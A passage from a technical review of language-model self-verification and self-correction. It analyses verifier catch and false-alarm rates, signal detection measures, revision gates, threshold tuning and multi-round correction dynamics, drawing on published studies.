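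Some of these false alarms may be cases where the answer key is debatable. One item gives the premise that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answer to be "no" and flagged the response that matched the key.

#### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

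The strength of the model that wrote the answer had little effect on the false-alarm rate but a large effect on the catch rate. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mathematical errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To rule out differences in the problems as the cause, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model and repeated the draw eight times.

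Weak models tend to contradict themselves. Asked for the chance that two random primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the chance was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and flagged the answer. Strong models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so there is no contradiction for a verifier to detect.

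A better solver therefore reduces the value of checking, because it makes fewer errors and a smaller share of them can be caught. If a model is right half the time and a verifier catches 68% of its errors, the caught errors make up 34% of all answers. If a stronger model is right 80% of the time and the verifier catches 17% of its errors, they make up 3.4%. Even a perfect reviser could raise accuracy by no more than 34 percentage points in the first case and 3.4 in the second. Calculating break-even accuracy from fixed rates is optimistic here, because it holds the catch rate constant as initial accuracy rises.

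How much a stronger verifier helps depends partly on how hard the problems are. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving were also steadily better at judging. On hard mathematics problems, judging performance levelled off at an average of about 65% across right and wrong answers. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict also caught more errors on easier problems, but their catch rates still fell as the solver became stronger.

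In most pairings, the verifiers rejected fewer than 30% of right answers, a far lower false-alarm rate than GPT-4's on graph colouring. But the tasks differ as well as the models, so the comparison doesn't show how much newer models have improved. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers also gives rare errors on easy problems more weight than they would have in practice.

### Checking your own work or another model's

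The chance of repeating the same error, *m*, should be highest when a model checks itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in different families. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science.

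Models were more likely to pass a wrong answer if it was their own or came from a model in the same family. This tendency was stronger in models that were better at solving problems, though they passed slightly fewer wrong answers from other families than weaker solvers did.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were, by converting the texts to vectors and comparing their directions. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more of each other's errors they accepted. This fits the idea that a verifier repeats the solver's mistakes, but it could also mean that a verifier finds reasoning in a familiar style more convincing. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

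Models may also gain little from checking their answers because they already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. A phrase like "let me check" doesn't prove that a model checked anything, but if the model did correct its simpler mistakes while solving, the errors left in its first answer would be the ones it can't detect.

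Training for reasoning had the same effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35.4 percentage points on average, but made them accept more of their own errors as correct. It also improved their judgement of answers from other model families.

#### Gain from resampling

Lu and colleagues judge a verifier's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of passed answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept producing new answers until the verifier passed one. In the running example, 91.9% of the passed answers are right, so the verifier gain is 11.9 points. With the same verifier, revising the flagged answers gained only 2.2 points.

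Verifier gain can be far higher than the real gain from resampling when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a solver always gets half the problems right and practically never solves the rest, and a verifier catches 90% of errors with no false alarms. Of the answers that pass, 91% are right, so the verifier gain is 41 points. But resampling would gain almost nothing, because on each problem in the harder half the solver would keep trying until the verifier passed a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on 144 solver-verifier pairs and found that it correlated well with the real gains from up to ten attempts. This result supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but not to predict the size of a gain.

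Gains from verification were largest on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics. They were smaller on questions of science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Like graph colouring, Sudoku and the logic puzzles have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. The gains on them suggest that GPT-4's failure in 2023 wasn't a permanent limit of language models on this kind of task, though the largest gains came from pairing models from different families rather than from self-checking.

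### How much the verdicts leave open

The systems in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues keep the answers that pass and discard or replace the rest. They don't revise answers, so fix and break rates don't apply. When a system does revise, similar verdict rates can lead to opposite results. In the tests by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4's verdict rates were fairly close for the Game of 24 and Blocksworld. With self-checking, it solved 15 more problems in Blocksworld but two fewer in the Game of 24, even though the Game of 24 had many more errors to fix. When revising, GPT-4 could usually make a workable plan but seldom found an expression equal to 24.

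The MATH500 results show how wide the range of possible outcomes can be. The lowest value in each range below assumes that the reviser breaks every flagged right answer and repairs no wrong ones, and the highest assumes that it repairs every flagged wrong answer and breaks no right ones.

| Model | Change that the verdicts allow (points) | Verifier gain (points) | Measured change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
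| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.8 to +27.0 | +20.2 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 to +3.0 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.8 to +4.8 | +3.8 | 0.0 |

The verdicts can be used to calculate how high a reviser's break rate can be, relative to its fix rate, before revision lowers accuracy. By the earlier test based on flag precision, the break rate divided by the fix rate must be less than the number of flagged wrong answers divided by the number of flagged right ones. For the 8B model, this limit is 135/29, or 4.7. Its break rate was 8/29 and its fix rate 18/135, a ratio of 2.1, so revision raised accuracy. For GPT-4's first answers on graph colouring, the limit is about 5, even though its verdicts were no better than chance, because 84 of the 100 colourings were wrong. A reviser that fixed one in four of the flagged errors would have raised accuracy there, even if it had broken every right colouring that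 GPT-4 rejected.

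## Choosing how readily the verifier flags

A verifier's false-alarm rate can fall because the verifier has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it flags fewer answers, both right and wrong, and so misses more errors. The false-alarm rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Discrimination and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two with a simple model. Suppose each verdict depends on some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong, and the verifier flags the answer when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies from item to item. It follows one bell curve for right answers and another, centred higher, for wrong answers. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.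 Both come from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*a*)

*k* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*a*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive *k* means that the verifier is reluctant to flag, and a negative *k* means that it flags readily. (Most papers write *c* for the criterion, but *c* is the correction rate here. In this section, *k* is always the criterion and not the cost of a revision.)

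In tests by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 90.8% of wrong solutions and 18.5% of right ones. Since *z*(0.908) is 1.33 and *z*(0.185) is −0.90, *d*′ is about 2.2 and *k* is about −0.2. The verifier distinguishes wrong solutions from right ones well, with a slight bias towards flagging.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. The usual remedy is a log-linear correction, which adds half an event to each count and one item to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this correction, and the table below uses it for the two trained Llama models.

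| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *k* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mathematical solutions | 90.8% | 18.5% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Running example | 70% | 15% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 66% | 9.8% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B, MATH500 | 13% | 0% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | 93.5% | 95.8% | −0.2 | −1.6 |

The two Llama models have very different catch rates but a similar *d*′. The 70B model's low catch rate therefore seems to come mainly from a high threshold for flagging, and a lower threshold might have caught many more errors. But its *d*′ is uncertain because the model raised no false alarms on 385 right answers. If its true false-alarm rate were 1%, *d*′ would be about 1.2. GPT-4's verdicts on graph colouring had the highest catch rate in the table but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

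### The trade-off curve

If only the threshold moves, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate rise or fall together along a curve:

*h* = Φ(*z*(*a*) + *d*′),

where Φ reverses *z* and turns a position back into a share. This is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The running example has a *d*′ of 1.56. Raising its threshold until false alarms fall from 15% to 5% would lower the catch rate from 70% to 47%. Lowering the threshold until the catch rate reaches 85% would double the false alarms to 30%. Better discrimination puts the verifier on a higher curve. With a *d*′ of 2.2, it would catch 88% of errors at the same 15% false-alarm rate.

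The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread for right and wrong answers, which may not be true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials in which three models told true from false on factual questions. On a graph of *z*(*h*) against *z*(*a*), equal spreads would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. If the running example had a slope of 0.6, cutting false alarms to 5% would leave a catch rate of 56%. The formula would then give a *d*′ of 1.8 instead of 1.6, even though only the threshold had moved.

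A small change in *d*′ between distant operating points is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination. If two verifiers both give confidence scores, an engineer can avoid the assumption by trying many thresholds on each and comparing their catch rates at the same false-alarm rate.

### When to revise a single answer

The best threshold depends on what the reviser does with a flag. Suppose a particular answer has probability *q* of being wrong. Revising it produces a repair with probability *q*·*f* and a regression with probability (1 − *q*)·*b*. If a regression costs as much as λ repairs, and computation is free, revision is worthwhile when

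*q*·*f* > λ·(1 − *q*)·*b*,

which rearranges to

*q* / (1 − *q*) > λ·*b* / *f*.

The left side is the odds that the answer is wrong. In the running example, *b*/*f* is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so with λ = 1 the system should revise any answer with more than a 44% chance of being wrong. With λ = 3, the odds must exceed 2.4, which corresponds to a 71% chance of being wrong.

This rule doesn't mention initial accuracy, but accuracy affects how much evidence it takes to reach those odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is wrong are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Evidence multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among wrong answers than among right ones. The rule then becomes

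likelihood ratio > λ · *p*/(1 − *p*) · *b*/*f*.

With λ = 1, the required ratio is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 at 80% initial accuracy, 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 at 90% and 15.2 at 95%.

If the verifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the likelihood ratio of a flag is *h*/*a*, or 0.70/0.15 = 4.7 in the example. That is high enough at 80% but not at 90%, which is why the step helps in one case and hurts in the other. But 4.7 is an average over strong and weak flags. Under the bell-curve model, the weakest flags, on answers whose evidence only just passes the threshold, have a ratio of only exp(*d*′·*k*) = 1.5, so even at 80% the system acts on many flags that aren't worth acting on.

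The next table moves the example's threshold along its curve and keeps the fix rate at 50% and the break rate at 40%.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio of the weakest flags | Net change per 1,000 at 80% | At 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 85% | 0.7 | −11 | −66 |
| 15% | 70% | 1.5 | +22 | −19 |
| 6% | 50% | 3.4 | +31 | +4 |
| 2% | 31% | 7.3 | +25 | +8 |
| 0.5% | 16% | 16.5 | +14 | +6 |

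In each accuracy column, the best row is the one whose weakest flags come closest to the required ratio. At 90% accuracy, the verifier should leave more than two thirds of the errors unflagged to avoid most of the false alarms. The same verifier and reviser then gain about eight correct answers per 1,000 instead of losing 19.

These figures assume that the reviser does equally well at every threshold. Zhang points out that predicting whether an answer is wrong is different from predicting whether a revision will help, because an uncertain answer may still be wrong after a second attempt. If a score can predict repairs and regressions directly, it is better to revise when the chance of a repair exceeds λ times the chance of a regression. A verifier's stated confidence also may not match the actual error rate. If only 40% of the answers that it rates "70% likely to be wrong" are wrong, the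 threshold has to allow for that.

### Moving the threshold with prompts and steering

If the verifier gives a confidence score, the cut-off is the easiest thing to adjust, since changing it needs no new model calls. Without a score, developers usually change the prompt.

Before their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri added a sentence telling each verifier that solutions like the ones it was checking rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for needless reports than for missed errors. The false-alarm rate fell by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. It fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could be due to chance. A sentence urging strictness raised that model's false-alarm rate by 12.3 points, but a plain restatement of the task also raised it, by 6.8. None of the three sentences had much effect on two Gemma models. So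 a prompt's meaning poorly predicts how far it will move the verifier's threshold for flagging errors.

Telling the verifier what happens after the check can also have surprising effects. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about 3 points higher when the prompt said it would have to make repairs only if it reported an error than when it would have to make them either way. A model avoiding extra work would have done the opposite. Across the two Qwen models, every statement about what happens after the check that significantly changed *d*′ lowered it.

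Experiments on other yes-or-no decisions suggest that prompts mostly move the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports this result for decisions about whether to refuse a request. Temperature is a less selective control, since raising it in Cacioli's tests changed both the criterion and the models' discrimination.

With an open model, a developer can also shift the threshold by steering the model's internal activations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested this on decisions about whether to use a tool. Steering moved the threshold without significantly changing discrimination, and training a model to imitate its own steered version had the same effect. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready to act.

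Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, steered verifiers that check mathematical solutions step by step. They collected pairs of verdicts in which the same verifier missed an error on one attempt and found it on another. They then averaged the differences in activations just before those verdicts to get a "strictness" vector. Adding this vector everywhere caught more errors but rejected more correct solutions, and adding a leniency vector did the reverse.

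To improve on this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues trained a small probe to predict from the activations whether a solution was correct. Their system, VerifySteer, then made the verifier stricter on doubtful solutions and more lenient on the rest. With Qwen3-1.7B on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labelled errors, it scored 3.7 points higher than combining several sampled verdicts, while using a quarter of the computation. The score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones, where it also had to find the first wrong step. The gain probably comes from better discrimination rather than a better threshold, because the probe supplies information that the original verdict had not used.

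### Voting over several verdicts

Another option is to ask for several verdicts and flag the answer only if enough of them agree. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, published in February 2026, compared three voting rules with nine samples each. It used eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense problems. The values of *d*′ and *k* below are calculated from the published rates.

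| Flag the answer if | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *k* | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a single verdict is "wrong" | 68.3% | 33.1% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6% | 69.1% | 1.1 | −1.1 | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 30.1% | 1.1 | 0.0 | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| all nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 5.4% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

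Voting greatly changed how readily the verifier flagged answers, but only slightly improved its ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. If the nine verdicts had been independent, a majority vote would have caught 88% of errors and flagged 14% of right answers. The actual majority vote did barely better than a single verdict because the model mostly made the same judgement each time. A team can use voting to make the verifier stricter or more lenient, but this requires nine verdicts instead of one.

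The paper concludes that every rule breaks more answers than it fixes. The last two columns are the corruption and correction rates, which have different denominators, so the conclusion depends on initial accuracy. A rule lowers accuracy when initial accuracy is above its break-even point, which ranges from 27% for the "any" rule to 37% for the unanimous rule. The models' first answers were right about 52% of the time on average, so all four rules would indeed lower accuracy, by an estimated 1.4 points with the unanimous rule and 7.2 with "any". The paper's figures are averages over repeated rounds of revision, so they don't describe a single pass.

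Its own method, Thought-ICS, changes the reviser more than the verifier. The model writes its solution one step at a time. If the verifier flags the answer, the model looks for the first faulty step, keeps everything before it and writes a new continuation. When the answer key was used to choose which answers to revise, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary solutions.

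Without the key, the outcome depended on how the loop ended. When the verifier eventually passed an answer, the loop had made only 2.5% of right first answers wrong and had fixed 6.4% of wrong ones. When the verifier flagged an answer but the model then found no faulty step, 51.3% of right first answers had become wrong. When the loop ran out of rounds, 77.4% of right first answers had become wrong. The final version of the method therefore restores the first answer in the last two cases. This limits the damage from false alarms but doesn't change how often they occur.

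| Average over 48 combinations of model and test | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary first answers | 45.6% |
| First answers written step by step | 52.2% |
| After correction, without restoring first answers | 51.5% |
| After correction, with restoring | 53.5% |

These averages, calculated from the paper's results, show that about 6.5 of the 8 points gained came from writing the first answer in steps, and a little over one point came from correction with the safeguard. Some models benefited much more from the safeguard than others. On AIME competition problems, gpt-oss-20b scored 61% at first, 30% after correction without the safeguard and 63% after correction with it.

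### Learned gates

A gate can also be a small classifier trained to predict when revision will help. Zhang trained these gates with standard methods such as logistic regression, using examples where revision had repaired or broken an answer. The gates' inputs were available after the first answer and included its length, the probabilities the model gave its words, the model's confidence in the chosen option and whether the parser could read the answer.

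The gate's clearest success is with Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The model scored 80.8% when the system kept every first answer, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the gate. The gate let through 276 repairs and 106 regressions. Revising everything would have left 278 fewer correct answers than keeping every first answer, so the gate must have blocked 448 more regressions than repairs.

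Other gates prevented large gains. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, the test of causal claims, but with its gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. The model may have gained by giving the more common answer more often, so the missed gain may be weak evidence of how well the gate recognises reasoning errors.

Zhang's counts show what passed the gate for four settings. The last two columns value each outcome in repairs, counting a regression as minus three repairs.

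| Model and test set | Repairs kept | Regressions kept | Change, revise all (points) | Change, gate (points) | Value at λ = 3, revise all | Value at λ = 3, gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 369 of 381 | 24 of 44 | +25.5 | +26.2 | 249 | 297 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 81 of 96 | 17 of 40 | +1.7 | +2.0 | −24 | 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 191 of 213 | 30 of 49 | +7.3 | +7.2 | 66 | 101 |
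| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 138 of 301 | 33 of 50 | +11.2 | +4.7 | 151 | 39 |

The DeepSeek gate kept 46% of the repairs and 66% of the regressions, which is worse than choosing answers at random. The other three blocked regressions more often than repairs. Phi-4's gate slightly lowered accuracy compared with revising everything, but a team that counts a regression as three repairs would still prefer it. (Zhang hasn't confirmed that the two sets of counts come from the same runs, although each reproduces the matching accuracy.)

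The gates beat both keeping every answer and revising every answer in 19 of 25 settings on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause, though many of those wins were by less than 0.2 points. On BoolQ, simple rules based only on the format of the first answer gained a median of 0.4 points over keeping every answer, compared with 0.5 for the full gates. This suggests that some gates may mostly detect badly formatted answers, although the runs with simple rules weren't matched to the runs with full gates.

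Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. Some of the older training code chose its thresholds on the validation data it was given, and many results have no record showing that the tuning and test questions were separate. The 86.0% may therefore be too high. Gates also need labelled examples from the system they will control, and Zhang didn't test whether a gate trained on one model or task works on another.

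### A threshold that moves by itself

How readily a verifier flags can change without anyone adjusting it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that false alarms dropped after an earlier check and repair, even though the solution to be judged and the instructions stayed identical.

They also measured catch rates on faulty solutions to find out whether discrimination or the threshold had changed. For the main prompt wording, the next table compares an empty conversation with one that contained a check and repair. *d*′ and *k* are again calculated from the published rates.

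| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *k* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The criterion, *k*, moved towards flagging less in all 15 combinations of model and wording. After a correction for multiple tests, 13 of those changes were significant, but none of the changes in *d*′ were. Discrimination may still have improved, because the estimates of *d*′ rose in 13 of the 15 combinations and the design measured *d*′ only half as precisely as *k*. For Qwen3.6-27B, the estimated change in *d*′ is larger than the change in *k*. The evidence that only the criterion moved is stronger for the other two models.

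A team that monitors only flagged answers would probably mistake the change for an improvement. If 90% of first answers were right, Qwen3.6-27B's flag precision would rise from 35% to 39%, but the team would not see the few extra errors the model missed.

In this case, flagging less probably helped. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 to be wrong. Another eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one pointed to a likely mistake in the labels. In one of the 41 wrong flags, the verifier's explanation was that a calculation was right but "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". Nearly all of the reduction in Ministral's false alarms came from arithmetic and algebra flags, and none of the 21 such flags in the sample was defensible. The sample covers one model and one prompt, and no second reader checked the judgements.

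The benefit also depended on how often the models raised false alarms to begin with. When the two Qwen models reasoned before giving a verdict, which took about 18 times as many output tokens, their false alarm rate in an empty conversation fell to about 6%. An earlier check and repair still lowered the rate by nearly a fifth compared with the unrelated exchange, but the average accuracy on right and wrong solutions no longer rose.

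Ministral's false alarms fell by 10.3 points when the check in the earlier exchange had reported an error, but didn't clearly change when it hadn't. Only Ministral showed this difference, and the researchers didn't assign the earlier verdicts at random, so the verdicts may not have caused it.

The two Gemma models didn't follow this pattern. The researchers had excluded them from the main analysis because their false-alarm rates didn't change in response to the trial sentences about strictness and leniency. An earlier check and repair made no clear difference to Gemma-4-26B and raised the false-alarm rate of Gemma-4-31B by 1.6 points. The result therefore applies to verifiers that respond to framing, and a developer can't assume even the direction of the effect for an untested model.

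Updating the model can also move the threshold. When Dong and colleagues tested decisions about using tools, the 2501 release of Mistral-Small-24B was biased against acting and the 2506 release was biased towards it, although both have the same number of parameters.

### Setting, freezing and rechecking the operating point

A threshold that looks best on one set of answers owes part of its score to chance, so the final estimate has to come from other answers. Zhang's newer training code follows this principle. It chooses the threshold from predictions on examples that each trial classifier hasn't seen, then applies it unchanged to a separate test set. The same approach works for a verifier's confidence score:

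1. Decide how many repairs a regression costs (λ) before looking at the results.
2. Split the questions into a tuning set and a test set. Keep all samples and paraphrases of a question in the same set, and have the code stop if any identifier appears in both. Zhang's code only reports an overlap.
3. Run the verifier and the reviser on every first answer in the tuning set, so that the log shows what revision would do at any threshold. The reviser's input has to match what it will receive in use.
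4. Calculate the value of each threshold, including the two extremes of keeping everything and revising everything:

```
for each candidate threshold t:
    flagged  = tuning rows with score >= t
    value[t] = repairs in flagged - λ * regressions in flagged
choose the t with the highest value
```

5. If several thresholds have nearly the same value, choose one from the middle of that range instead of an isolated peak. If no threshold clearly beats both extremes, use the better extreme. Even so, the policy that Zhang's selector chose scored below keeping every answer in 10 of 82 settings, so this step doesn't replace the final test.
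6. Freeze the threshold together with the model version, prompts, temperature, parser and conversation history. Starting a new conversation for each verdict removes one source of drift.
7. Run the frozen system once on the test set. Report the four rates, *d*′, *k* and the net value, next to the results of keeping and revising everything. If the result leads to another adjustment, the next estimate needs new test questions.
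8. Keep a fixed set of right and wrong first answers and run the verifier on it after every change to the model, prompt or pipeline. With 200 of each, the running example's *k* has a margin of error of about 0.14 and its *d*′ about 0.28. Comparing verdicts item by item will detect smaller shifts. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated two of their runs three months later on the same frozen items, the false-alarm rates matched to at least five decimal places.
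9. If *k* has moved but *d*′ hasn't, reset the threshold on tuning data. If *d*′ has fallen, a new threshold can't restore the lost discrimination, so look for the change that caused it.
10. Grade a random sample of live answers from time to time, including unflagged ones. The fixed set can't show whether initial accuracy has changed, and a rise from 80% to 90% more than doubles the likelihood ratio that a flag needs.

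## Running the check more than once

Many systems repeat the check-and-revise step until the verifier passes the answer or the system reaches a limit on rounds. If the rates from one round stayed the same, they would predict the result of every later round.

### A chain with two states

Suppose that every round corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *g* of the right ones. Accuracy after the next round is then

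*p*(next) = *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that the round corrects. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

Accuracy stops moving at the break-even accuracy, where gains equal losses:

limit = *c* / (*c* + *g*).

Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first equation gives

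*p*(next) − limit = (1 − *c* − *g*)(*p* − limit).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − *c* − *g*. In the running example, *c* is 0.35 and *g* is 0.06, so the limit is 85.4% and each round leaves 59% of the distance.

| After round | Starting at 80% | Starting at 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 82.2% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 85.9% |
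| 5 | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Limit | 85.4% | 85.4% |

If the first round helps, every later round helps by a smaller amount. If the first round hurts, they all hurt.

Even after accuracy reaches its limit, each round corrects about 51 of every 1,000 answers and makes about 51 correct answers wrong. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while about a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong each round.

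If *c* + *g* is more than 1, accuracy moves from one side of the limit to the other each round. The BoolQ model that Yang and colleagues trained only on wrong earlier answers corrected 98.9% of wrong answers and kept 1.3% of right ones. At those rates, an accuracy of 62% would fall to 38% after one round and rise to 61% after the next.

### When a pass ends the loop

The chain assumes that each round rechecks every answer. In many loops, answers that pass are final and only flagged ones go on to the next round, which changes the calculation considerably.

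In the running example, 740 answers pass the first check and are not checked again. After revision, 142 of the other 260 are right and 118 are wrong. If the same four rates hold for these 260, the second round corrects 41 wrong answers and breaks 9 right ones. Accuracy then reaches 85.5%, compared with 83.5% if the second round rechecks all 1,000 answers. With more rounds, it approaches 87.9%. If the initial accuracy is 90%, it falls to 88.1% in the first round, rises to 90.5% in the second and approaches 92.4% with more rounds.

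The loop does better because later rounds work only on doubtful answers. About 55% of these 260 answers are right, far below the break-even accuracy. Right answers that passed are not checked again, so they cannot be falsely flagged in later rounds.

This calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the verifier judges each revised answer independently of earlier rounds. A verifier that solves the problem itself and gets it wrong may flag the right answer in every round. When Stechly and colleagues stopped the loop as soon as the verifier passed an answer, GPT-4's accuracy on graph colouring still collapsed. A later pass may also be weaker evidence that an answer is right than an early one. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), solutions that passed the first check were the most accurate, followed by those that passed after correction.

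*interwhen* (2026) describes a variant in which the verifier checks a model's reasoning while the model is still working. The verifier interrupts only when it finds a fault. Otherwise the model continues, and may move between right and wrong on its own. The long-run success rate again depends on the ratio of good changes to bad ones, but here both include changes the model makes without an interruption.

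### How well the curves fit

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derived the two-state equations and tested them over five rounds on eight models and eight datasets. In each round, the model saw the question and its most recent answer, but no earlier ones. The researchers estimated *p*, *c* and *g* from a single round, used them to predict the curve, and compared it with the measured one.

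They report that the curves matched closely and that accuracy approached the limit without exceeding it. The evidence is a set of plots, without error figures, for only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset. Llama3-8B is the only model for which they show that the two rates stay nearly constant between rounds. The first round also tests very little, because the equation holds exactly for the answers used to calculate the rates. If a model converges quickly, most of its change happens in that round.

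A more demanding experiment set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to six values from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers to show it. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, as the theory predicts. But for tasks with free-form answers, the researchers randomly chose which questions started with a right answer. A model that starts at 80% on its own misses the hard questions, so its errors would be harder to correct than the ones in this test.

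The theory also explains how a prompt can make a model worse round after round. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell steadily towards a limit below its starting point. The paper suggests trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest limit, but how quickly accuracy approaches that limit also matters. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K (*c* = 7.5%, *g* = 0.1%), the limit is 99%, but accuracy would take about nine rounds to get halfway there from its starting point. Anyone running only two rounds should compare prompts by their accuracy after two rounds.

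With an oracle verifier, *g* is zero and the formula becomes

*p* after *t* rounds = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ(1 − *p*),

which approaches 100% for any *c* above zero. The paper reports a good match here as well. Stechly and colleagues ran a similar loop for longer, with a program whose verdicts were always correct, and GPT-4 still failed at least 62 of 100 Game of 24 problems after up to 15 rounds. Some problems seem to have a correction rate close to zero, which an average over all problems conceals.

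### Why the rates change between rounds

Even if every question had fixed rates, the averages would change, because each round removes the errors that are easiest to correct. Suppose that the running example consists of two groups:

- 700 routine problems, with 630 right at first. Each round corrects 70% of the wrong answers and spoils 3% of the right ones.
- 300 hard problems, with 170 right at first. Each round corrects 16% of the wrong answers and spoils 17% of the right ones.

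Together they give the familiar first-round result of about 70 corrections and 48 regressions. By the second round, most of the remaining errors are on hard problems, and the correction rate falls from 35% to 28%. The corruption rate falls only from 6.0% to 5.8%.

| Accuracy after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted from the average rates | 82.2% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
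| Actual, with two groups | 82.2% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 81.7% |

Accuracy peaks after the second round, and a team that trusted the average rates would keep going.

Code repair provides strong evidence of such differences. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten repair attempts on four programming benchmarks. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if every first attempt had failed. Among programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same wrong program for all ten attempts when the model was given only a critique, compared with about 49% when it was given the full history. The full history didn't improve recovery overall, and on the hardest benchmark it lowered recovery by 7.5 percentage points.

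The study also found that 53% of the improvement came at the first attempt. A chain with constant rates would give the same figure if each round closed 53% of the remaining distance. The repeated programs and the 36-fold difference are harder to explain with a single correction rate.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one corrected 16.7%. The paper attributes this difference to the stronger model making fewer but deeper errors. Errors that survive a round of checking may also be deeper and therefore harder to correct.

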